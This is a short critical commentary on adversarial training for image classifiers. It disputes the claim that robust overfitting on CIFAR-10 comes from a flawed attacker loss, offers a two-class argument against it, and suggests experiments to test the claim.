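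*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* reports that BETA training on CIFAR-10 reaches about the same robustness as standard methods without robust overfitting. It infers that robust overfitting is an "artifact" of using the wrong loss for the attacker and that a correct objective is enough to solve it. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the claim, reporting that the method performs similarly to the baselines at the best checkpoint and better at the last.

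The argument about the attacker's loss convincingly explains why PGD overestimates robustness, but it explains the decline in robust accuracy much less convincingly. The attacker maximises the same cross-entropy before and after the best checkpoint, so the flaw in the objective can't explain why robust accuracy rises for a hundred epochs and then falls. Standard adversarial training also has this flaw when the perturbation budget is small or when it uses half a million generated images, yet robust overfitting doesn't appear in either case.

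Problems with only two classes offer a cleaner test. Their cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^m), where m is the margin of the wrong class over the true one. Because this rises whenever m rises, both attackers choose the same perturbation and the supposed flaw disappears. Yet the two-class linear classifiers of Donhauser and colleagues still lost robustness when they fitted their training data as closely as possible. This result is evidence against the claim but doesn't settle it, because it compares classifiers with and without a penalty and doesn't follow image networks through training. Running PGD-AT on two CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, would be a more direct test. If robust accuracy still fell after the learning-rate cut, the choice of loss could not be the cause.

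BETA may well stop the decline for the same reason as the other remedies. An attack that tries nine targets and keeps the best probably makes the training images harder for the network to fit. Researchers could easily test this by comparing the share of training examples with a loss below 0.5 at the end of BETA training to the 40% or more that Hameed and Buesser found in plain training.
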